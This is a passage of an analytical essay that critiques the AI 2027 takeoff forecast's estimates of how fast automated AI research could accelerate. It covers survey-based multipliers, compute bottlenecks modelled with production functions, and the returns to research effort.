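| Factor | Range | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping runs early | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | 0.55 |
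| Better research taste because there are more researchers | 2 to 8 | 4 |
| Better research taste because each researcher is better | 1.5 to 5 | 2.74 |
| The SC's multiplier | 5 | 5 |

The midpoints multiply to about 370. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. If they had used 417 and kept the later multipliers in proportion, the formula for calendar time would give a takeoff of about eleven weeks instead of ten months.

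The only reason AI 2027 gives for rejecting this result is that it "feels too high". A better reason is that the first four factors repeat those on the SC's list. Across the two lists, the factors for flexible prioritisation come to 4.5, although AI 2027 expected a gain of only about 5 even for a single team given all the machines. Those for smaller experiments and less waste come to 3.3 each, which together would let the lab learn as much as it does today with less than a tenth of the compute. Without the four repeated factors, the product is 30, close to the 25 that AI 2027 adopted.

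Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted this style of estimate for the SC but rejected it for the SAR. They had some reason to treat the two differently, since they had surveys to compare with the SAR's list but none to compare with the SC's.

They concede that the 5 may also be too high. Whether it is depends on why the 417 was too high. If the only problem is that the SAR's list counts the same gains more than once, the 5 doesn't need to be lowered. If the individual guesses are too generous in general, the SC's list has the same flaw. Lowering 417 to 25 reduces its logarithm by 47%, and reducing the logarithm of the SC's 5.8 by the same percentage lowers the 5.8 to about 2.6. With that starting multiplier, the formula gives about seven months for the first gap instead of five.

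### The surveys

The other two methods draw on four small surveys.

| Survey | Question | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | How much faster would your research go with 10 times as much compute? | 185 | Median between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the high end |
| Slack poll | The same question | 6 AI safety researchers | Median 1.18 times as fast (range 1.01 to over 1.5) |
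| Slack poll | How fast would it go with a tenth of the compute? | 6 answers from 5 people | Median 0.6 times the current speed (range 0.2 to 1) |
| Survey of company researchers, November 2024 to March 2025 | How much faster would research go if everyone at your company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median? | 8 friends of the AI 2027 team, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Median 6.25 times as fast |
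| Forethought interviews, March 2024 | How fast would AI capabilities advance if your company had 30 copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast? | 5 current or former researchers at leading AI companies | About 1.5 to 20 times as fast, centred on about 5 |

Only the last two surveys drew entirely on people who had worked at leading AI companies, and they had 13 respondents in total. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the two polls as informal and unscientific but "better than nothing".

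### Building up from faster staff

The second method starts with a simpler case than the SAR, in which every OpenBrain employee becomes a digital copy who works 30 times as fast while the company's compute stays the same. The copies then have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work they experience, so Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much a shortage of compute slows research.

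The median answer in the Slack poll was that research would run at 60% of its current speed with a tenth of the compute. One respondent gave two answers, 100% for theoretical research and 50% for empirical research, and the median includes both. Without the 100% answer, it would be 50%. The calculation uses 40%, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's own judgement. They lowered the poll's median because they thought that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute than the people in the poll.

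Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to 40% of its previous value. A 30-fold cut is about one and a half tenfold cuts, so it reduces speed to 0.4^(log 30 / log 10) of the original. They give the result as 0.22, but it is 0.26. Staff who work 30 times as fast, at 26% effectiveness, make progress 7.7 times as fast. The starting figure should therefore be closer to 8 than to the 7 they use, which would raise the final estimate from 26 to about 29.

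This slip matters much less than the choice of 40%. With 50% the starting figure would be 11, and with the poll's actual median of 60% it would be 14, which would double the final estimate to 52. Using 40% instead made the forecast more cautious and brought the starting figure close to the 6.5 obtained by raising 30 to Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about whether to adjust the estimate further because AI researchers don't need to sleep. That might make them 60 or 100 times as fast as humans instead of 30, and the same formula would then give about 12 or 16. Lifland would raise the starting figure to about 10. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, partly because working round the clock is worth less than thinking faster. He also thinks a question about a tenfold cut in compute can't support conclusions about a hundredfold one.

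From here, Kokotajlo and Lifland turn the simple case into the SAR in three steps.

1. **More workers.** The company has 30 times as many SARs as it had researchers. They multiply by 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.
2. **Better workers.** Every SAR is as good as the company's best researcher. They multiply by 2.5, with an interval of 1.25 to 5.
3. **Less variety.** For the blind spots that copies share, they "wildly guess" a factor between 0.28 and 0.95, or about a half.

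On AXRP, Lifland describes the multipliers as a mixture of surveys and rough calculations. The first step is one of the rough calculations, based on brainstorming what extra researchers could do when compute is scarce. These researchers could watch experiments and stop them early, think harder about each design and its results, and pursue work that needs few compute-heavy experiments, such as theory or interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally). Several of these gains also appear on the lists supporting the 5 and the 417, so the second method still relies partly on the kind of guess it was supposed to replace.

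The second step uses the survey of company researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of about 4, but the median was 6.25. This is the gain from replacing a company of median researchers with a company of the best ones. A real company is somewhere in between, and they assume it is exactly halfway on a logarithmic scale, so the remaining gain is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. A company whose best people already choose most of the experiments would have less to gain.

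Kokotajlo and Lifland's treatment of the later milestones also supports using a smaller number. For those milestones, they count only the research-taste part of the survey's answer, 3.25, because an AI workforce will have plenty of engineering labour. SARs already have that labour, so the same reasoning would give the square root of 3.25, or about 1.8.

Multiplying everything together gives 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

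### Asking about the speedup directly

The third method relies on fewer assumptions, because Forethought asked people about something close to the SAR. The interviewers described a company with enough extra compute to run copies of its staff, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the recent rate. They then asked how long the company would take to make several years' worth of normal progress.

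Some answers depended heavily on the period. One researcher thought that three years of progress would take two, a speedup of 1.5, but that 30 years of progress would take ten, a speedup of 3. Another expected a smaller speedup over the longer period, with three years of progress taking under four months and ten years of progress taking three or four years. The most optimistic answer was 60 years of progress in three. Excluding that person lowers the geometric mean of the answers from about 5 to 3.7, and the method's final result from 24 to about 18.

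Forethought found its interviewees through professional contacts and warns that the group probably best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress over the next decade. A broader sample of researchers might well have given lower estimates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the central answer of 5 twice. They double it to convert overall progress into software progress, which they take to be half of the total. They then multiply by the same 2.5 as before, because the interviewees had imagined copies of every employee instead of copies of the best. The result is 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

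Doubling the overall speedup to get the software speedup is a good approximation only for large speedups. If software supplies half of progress and becomes S times as fast, overall progress becomes (S + 1)/2 times as fast. An overall speedup of 5 therefore requires a software speedup of 9 rather than 10, and an overall speedup of 1.5 requires 2 rather than 3. Software's share of progress matters more to the estimate. If software supplies two thirds of progress, as Redwood Research estimates, an overall speedup of 5 requires a software speedup of only 7, and the final estimate would be about 18 instead of 25.

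### Why the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the second and third methods more reliable than the first, and note that the two "surprisingly converged". This would be decent evidence, even with small samples, if the methods were independent, but both use a factor of 2.5, so any error in that number moves both results in the same direction. If the survey's median had been 4, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, the factor would be 2 and the estimates would be about 21 and 19. With a factor of 1.8, they would be about 19 and 17. The methods would agree just as well in each case, so their agreement is no evidence that 2.5 is right.

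The parts that are independent don't agree nearly as closely.

| Step | Second method | Third method |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of every employee, each 30 times as fast | 7 × 3 = 21 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Everyone as good as the best | × 2.5, giving 52 | × 2.5, giving 25 |
| Lost diversity | × about 0.5, giving 26 | No discount |

The two methods give separate estimates only in the first row, where the second method's estimate is twice the third's. The gap closes in the last row because only the second method includes a discount for lost diversity. The interviewees' answers don't include that loss either, because they had imagined copies of a whole varied workforce. Applying the discount to both methods gives 26 for the second and about 12 for the third, and applying it to neither gives 52 and about 25.

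The right treatment is probably somewhere in between. SARs must by definition match top researchers with different specialities, which rules out some of the loss, but copies with broad expertise could still share a blind spot. A twofold difference is also small compared with the intervals, so the methods are compatible, but they don't support 25 much better than 12 or 50.

If the later multipliers are scaled in proportion, the formula gives a takeoff of about 18 months when the SAR's multiplier is 12, and about six months when it is 52. The lowest answer in the Forethought interviews, an overall speedup of 1.5, would give a takeoff of about three years. It implies a software speedup of 2, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives the SAR a multiplier of 5, the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the SC.

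## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speedup

The 25-fold speedup depends heavily on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that a leading company with a tenth of its compute would still do research at 40% of its current speed. If losing that much compute would slow research more than they guess, a huge AI workforce would speed it up much less.

AI research is mostly experimental. Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works, and a small trial can mislead them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

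Automation would make the shortage acute, because far more researchers would need the same machines for their experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), OpenAI's computers can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and an AI system uses about half a million on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

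### Two formulas for labour and compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The Cobb-Douglas function, introduced above, is the simplest one in this debate:

progress = labour^a × compute^b

Progress here means the pace of software improvement, and progress, labour and compute are all measured as multiples of their current levels. The exponents set how much each input matters. If both are 0.5 and labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, the pace rises by a factor of 1,000^0.5, or about 32. Another thousandfold increase in labour would multiply it by about 32 again. Each extra worker adds less than the one before, but the pace has no upper limit as labour grows.

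The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for a limit. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

progress = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ is calculated from the elasticity of substitution, σ, as ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity measures how readily a company can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and progress has a ceiling.

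If the elasticity is 0.71, ρ is −0.4. With 1,000 times the labour, labour^ρ falls to 0.063, and the pace is (0.5 × 0.063 + 0.5)^(−2.5), or 4.9 times today's. With infinite labour, labour^ρ falls to zero, and the pace is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times today's. A company with 1,000 times the labour is therefore already close to the maximum pace that adding researchers can achieve.

The table gives the ceilings for other elasticities, calculated the same way. Tom Davidson lists most of them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The last column shows the calendar time under each ceiling, calculated with the earlier formula, the takeoff forecast's human-only times and a multiplier that stops rising when it reaches the ceiling.

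| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Length of takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 59 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 21 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 13 | 102 | 1.7 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | None | 0.85 |

Raising the elasticity from 0.71 to 0.87 shortens takeoff from two decades to under two years, and nobody can measure the elasticity of AI research that precisely. The short takeoffs also rest on the generous assumption that the workforce reaches the ceiling on the forecast's schedule. With an elasticity of 0.91, a 250-fold speedup needs about 160 million times today's labour, compared with 62,500 times under Cobb-Douglas.

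The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.71, it is about 16 if compute has a weight of one third and under 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds.

### What the forecast assumes

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenth of the compute would give 40% of the speed. This implies a production function, though they don't write one down. The exponent on compute, b, satisfies 0.1^b = 0.4, so it is about 0.4. They also assume that every further tenfold cut has the same proportional effect, which makes the function Cobb-Douglas and means there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. If the exponents add up to 1, the exponent on labour is 0.6. With compute held fixed, staff who work 30 times as fast would then make progress 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as fast, slightly more than the 7 in the forecast. With 1,000 times the labour, progress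 would be 63 times as fast.

The AI 2027 takeoff model assigns a smaller gain to extra workers than to faster ones. It estimates that 30 times as many workers would multiply the pace of progress by only 3, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. When speed and numbers are combined, 900 times the labour produces 21 times the progress, for an overall exponent of about 0.45.

A single question about a tenfold cut in compute can't reveal a ceiling. If compute and labor are complements, each further cut slows research more than the last, and seeing that pattern takes at least two data points. The Slack poll behind the guess, which had six AI safety researchers as respondents, provides two. The median answers were an 18% gain from ten times the compute and a 40% loss from a tenth of it. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the gain implies a compute exponent of 0.07 and the loss implies 0.22.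 Complements would produce an exponent that rises like this as compute gets scarcer. A CES function that passes through both medians has an elasticity of about 0.63 and puts the ceiling on the speedup at about 38. Six responses are too few to settle the matter, but they fit a ceiling better than they fit the function the forecast derives from them.

### The argument from other industries

Shortly before the AI 2027 scenario appeared, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that computing power for experiments is a bottleneck. Earlier estimates by Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had suggested that a software-driven intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. Erdil and Barnett think that it is not the only input and that an explosion is therefore unlikely.

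Erdil and Barnett offer three pieces of evidence. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Decades of better programming tools have automated much of the coding in research without an explosion in results. Economists have also estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett say that with an elasticity this low, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

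None of this evidence is strong, as they acknowledge. Compute and software may have grown together because investors were paying for both. Better programming tools still left people to do the rest of the research, so the modest results may reflect a shortage of human labour rather than compute. The argument relies most on the manufacturing figure, which comes from a very different activity.

Davidson's reply in the Forethought note is mostly about that figure. Economists typically estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research would change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might do so in days or weeks. The data also cover companies that hired more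 workers, not ones whose workers became much smarter.

These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they don't establish a higher number. Davidson argues for one by judging which ceilings are plausible. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But he concedes that anyone who expects a compute bottleneck will accept the low ceiling. His intuition is also not independent of the takeoff forecast. He refers readers to Kokotajlo and Lifland for more on the possible speedups, and they refer readers to him on experiment compute.

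In the table, a thousandfold increase in research labour raises the pace to 32 times today's with a ρ of 0 and 10 times with a ρ of −0.2. This gap seems to conflict with what Davidson also says, that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until AI has increased research labour more than a thousandfold.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more easily companies can substitute compute for people, the more their compute per employee should have grown as its relative price fell.

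When they measured compute directly, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and 1,000 times the labour would make progress about 330 times as fast. They also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

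| Data used | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would mean a ceiling a little above 300. They also point out a sign that the raw-compute version is wrong. If it were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero.

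The near-frontier version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate then depends only on whether companies with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive. They did not, but companies racing to expand might hire quickly no matter how well chips can replace people. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

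Both later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate of the elasticity. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still left the experiment bottleneck to future research.

There is better evidence on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that minimises its costs divides its spending between inputs in proportion to their exponents. They cite an estimate that staff account for about a third of the cost of developing frontier models, which suggests an exponent of one third for labour and two thirds for compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025) also use about two thirds for compute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They calculate that this cuts the returns to adding AI researchers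 to about a third, which is too little for progress to keep accelerating.

With a labour exponent of one third, 1,000 times the labour gives only 10 times the progress, even with no ceiling. Staff who worked 30 times as fast would make research about 3 times as fast, instead of 7. That would lower the survey-based estimate of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier from 26 to about 12. If the later multipliers fell in proportion, takeoff would lengthen to about a year and a half. The exponent therefore matters a lot early on, when the workforce is still far below any ceiling.

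### Algorithms that need scale

Compute might also limit progress by limiting the size of the final training run. Some algorithms save a larger share of compute as models get bigger, so those savings stop growing if a company stops scaling up.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Ho's account of the results, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance in runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. Extrapolating to 10^23 calculations gives a saving of over 20,000-fold. Most of that saving comes from switching to transformers and from a better balance between model size and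 the amount of training data.

This growing saving would appear in standard estimates as years of steady software progress, even if researchers had discovered nothing new. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Once algorithm quality has caught up with compute, improving it further has no effect until the company uses more training compute.

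In the takeoff forecast, this mainly casts doubt on the human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need on fixed hardware, but everyone's sense of what AI researchers achieve in a year comes from a period when training compute was growing four- to fivefold annually. If some of that progress came from scaling, the human-only times are too short, and the forecast takeoff is too fast even if the multiplier is correct.

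Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, similarly reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the finding. Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that past progress favoured large scales. Ho is more cautious, because Gundlach's largest runs used about 10^18 calculations and the headline number extrapolates across another five orders of magnitude. The study also measured improvements in algorithms but not in data, which Ho thinks may account for most software progress. It implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of a little over two each year, while his best guess for all software progress is a factor of ten. He adds that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training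 compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because companies that expect to have ten times the compute in a couple of years look for methods that work at that scale. If their compute were fixed, they would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university labs already do. Whether many such methods exist is unknown.

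Ho and Davidson are on opposite sides of the argument, but their estimates are not far apart. After weighing all this, Ho gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. In the Forethought note, Davidson gives a very similar outcome a 10 to 40% chance.

### Getting more from each experiment

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments need compute and say that their multipliers already account for this. They argue that AI researchers would ease the bottleneck by running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and choosing better experiments, but these remedies have very different limits.

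Cutting waste can help only until the waste is gone. If half of a lab's compute goes to failed or badly run experiments, fixing that doubles the useful compute once. Running smaller experiments can help more. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab that can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size can do 1,000 times as many tests. A one-off improvement in prediction would raise the limit on the speedup without removing it, but AI that kept getting better at prediction would keep raising the limit. Paino's remark suggests that people, at least, often predict frontier results badly.

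Choosing better experiments avoids the ceiling altogether because the lab learns more from each experiment, which is also why it gets round Amdahl's law. In the formulas, this skill multiplies the whole production function instead of adding to labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on it for the later milestones, where their multipliers reach 250 and 2,000, and they expect sharply diminishing returns without it. An elasticity below 1 therefore makes those multipliers depend on how much better than the best humans an AI can be at choosing experiments, but doesn't by itself refute them.

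Davidson also replies in the Forethought note that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments on such models. It can also run more AI researchers if the method reduces the compute they need. When both inputs double, a CES function gives double the progress whatever the elasticity, so the ceiling rises as software improves. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism of the whole debate. A CES function describes output at one moment, but an intelligence explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same machines more productive later.

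A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier, which need more compute as models grow. Davidson responds that the world has been able to run fewer of these over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Software progress did not slow down, so near-frontier experiments can't have been a tight bottleneck. This argument would be strong if measured software progress reflected new discoveries. If much of it came from applying old ones at larger scale, as Gundlach's results suggest, progress could have looked steady while researchers were finding less.

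### What would settle it

The most direct test would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. Cunningham and colleagues call this ideal but expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

Asking that question today would help to measure the exponents but would provide almost no evidence about a ceiling. The next table uses the same equal weights as before and shows how much faster progress gets when labour doubles and compute stays fixed.

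| Elasticity | Gain from doubling labour now | Gain from doubling it after a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.83 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.71 | 38% | 9% |

A survey could not distinguish 38% from 41%. The difference becomes large enough to measure only after labour has grown a great deal relative to compute. AI companies may be starting to provide that evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If each further doubling of AI labour adds less to research progress than the last, even as the AI itself improves, then the compute bottleneck is real. Research budgets would also provide evidence, because cheap AI labour should push a growing share of spending towards experiments if labour and compute are complements, and towards running more AI researchers if they are substitutes. Cunningham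 and colleagues found no public data on that split.

Such a test could easily make weak AI look like a shortage of compute. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model as their budget for both AI and experiments grew. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents could pay for more experiments, so they had probably run out of good ideas. A fair test needs AI that is at least as good as people at deciding what to try.

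Researchers could test whether software progress depends on scale by repeating Gundlach's comparison with much larger models, or by tracking the best model that anyone can train on a fixed budget. If that model keeps improving as quickly even after the largest training runs stop growing, software progress doesn't depend on scale in the way the sceptics fear.

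## Diminishing returns and the step to a superintelligent AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed directly how long humans would need to get from the SC to the SAR. They estimated 19 years for the next gap, from the SAR to the SIAR, using a rule about how quickly research gets harder. The rule depends on the returns to research effort (r), the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. On fixed hardware, r also determines whether self-improving AI speeds up or slows down.

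### Why the threshold is 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold with an imaginary lab. The lab has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting faster as long as the requirement rises by only half each time.

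Research gets harder in both cases. The dividing line between them is where each doubling of ability takes exactly twice as much research as the previous one, because a workforce that is twice as productive then needs the same time as before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. This ratio is 1 when r is 1, and it falls as r rises. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

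| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings (days) | When progress would become infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | After 9 months |
| 4 | 0.59 | 30, 18, 11, 6, 4 | After 2.5 months |

Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. At 0.7, the five doublings take about ten months and make the software 32 times as good, which Forethought very roughly compares to a year of today's progress from software and hardware combined. r can't stay above 1 forever, because infinitely fast progress is impossible.

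How quickly progress accelerates also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. In the standard formula, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort. A higher λ means extra researchers help more, a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and r is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises only if λ is larger than β.

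*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which make r about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because teams often duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

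The threshold also assumes that extra researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu show that if extra researchers can't, an explosion requires returns so high that even a constant human workforce could produce one.

### Where the 19 years come from

By definition, going from the SAR to the SIAR takes twice as many doublings of ability as going from an automated median researcher to the SAR. If r stays constant, it also takes twice as many doublings of cumulative effort.

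1. By the time a company can automate its median researcher, the field has accumulated about 10 years of research, measured at its 2025 pace.
2. Humans would need another 5 years to reach the SAR. The total rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5.
3. Twice as many doublings means multiplying by 1.5 twice, so the SIAR needs a total of 15 × 1.5², or 33.75 years.
4. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 18.75, or about 19.

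If the step from the median researcher to the SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the total would double from 10 to 20 years. Reaching the SIAR would then take 20 × 2², or 80 years in total, leaving 60 after the SAR. With the forecast's multipliers, 19 years of human research take under four months of calendar time, and 60 years take about eleven months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the 10 years as a quick estimate, and the simulation uses it in every run. If the estimate were 20 years, the gap would be 14 human-only years, and if it were 5, the gap would be 30. The result is therefore less sensitive to the size of the stock than to the length of the step that follows.

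The 5-year estimate combines an estimated four years from the SC to the SAR with up to three years from the median researcher to the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the automated median researcher would arrive up to three calendar months before the SC, and they mistakenly convert this to three human-only years using the SC's multiplier of 5. Three months at that speed is only 15 months of human research, so the combined range should be 4 to 5¼ years instead of 4 to 7. The corrected range still includes their estimate of 5.

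Three FutureSearch forecasters also estimated this gap, and their median was 11.5 human-only years. That is less research than in the supplement, yet they expected it to take longer, a full calendar year. The difference apparently comes from how much they expected AI to speed up the work. Dividing one median by the other implies a speedup of roughly 12 times, compared with about 64 times in the formula.

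### The r implied by the calculation

The 19-year figure assumes that r stays constant but doesn't require a value for it. Kokotajlo and Lifland work out the implied value afterwards. They assume that going from the median researcher to the SAR raises the progress multiplier fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings. In the 5-year case, cumulative effort grows by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, so r is about 4. In the 10-year case, cumulative effort doubles once, so r is about 2.3.

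They attribute the fivefold increase to their survey of company researchers, but the survey's median was 6.25, or 3.25 for research taste alone. Those figures would make r about 4.5 or 2.9, respectively. The simulation's r is 2.8, closer to the lower value, because the multiplier rises tenfold in this gap, from 25 to 250, while cumulative effort rises 2.25-fold. The next section examines why the multiplier rises this much.

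The next table shows how long the gap would take to cross with other values, starting from 15 years of past research and keeping the forecast's multipliers. The columns differ in how many times better the SIAR is at research than the SAR. The 25-fold figure is the square of the fivefold step, and the tenfold figure matches the rise in the multiplier.

| r | Human-only years, 25-fold step | Calendar time | Human-only years, tenfold step | Calendar time |
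|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 3.5 months | 12 | 2 months |
| 2 | 60 | 11 months | 32 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 204 | 3.2 years | 87 | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 360 | 5.6 years | 135 | 2.1 years |
| 0.7 | 1,475 | 23 years | 387 | 6 years |

Lowering r from 4 to 1.2 lengthens the gap between the SAR and the SIAR from a few months to between one and three years, even though progress would still be accelerating. The AI 2027 scenario needs an r well above 1 to get from the SAR in August to the SIAR in November.

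### Estimates from past progress

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. Both values are well below 4, though they say 2 is within their own range of uncertainty.

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the effort behind it has grown. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record how many tests they run and how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is just below the threshold, but the standard error is large enough that the true value could be above it.

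Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. The median estimate is above 1 in all four fields, but the difference from 1 is not statistically significant in any of them. For each field, the researchers had only one average rate of software progress, and they used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for effort. They give the chess result more weight because its data are better, though chess engines are a less obvious guide to frontier AI than image recognition.

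In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026. It finds an r of 1.07 for how efficiently AI runs, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. This efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and r is the ratio of the logarithms of these two figures.

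| Evidence | Central estimate of r | 90% or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition (2024) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
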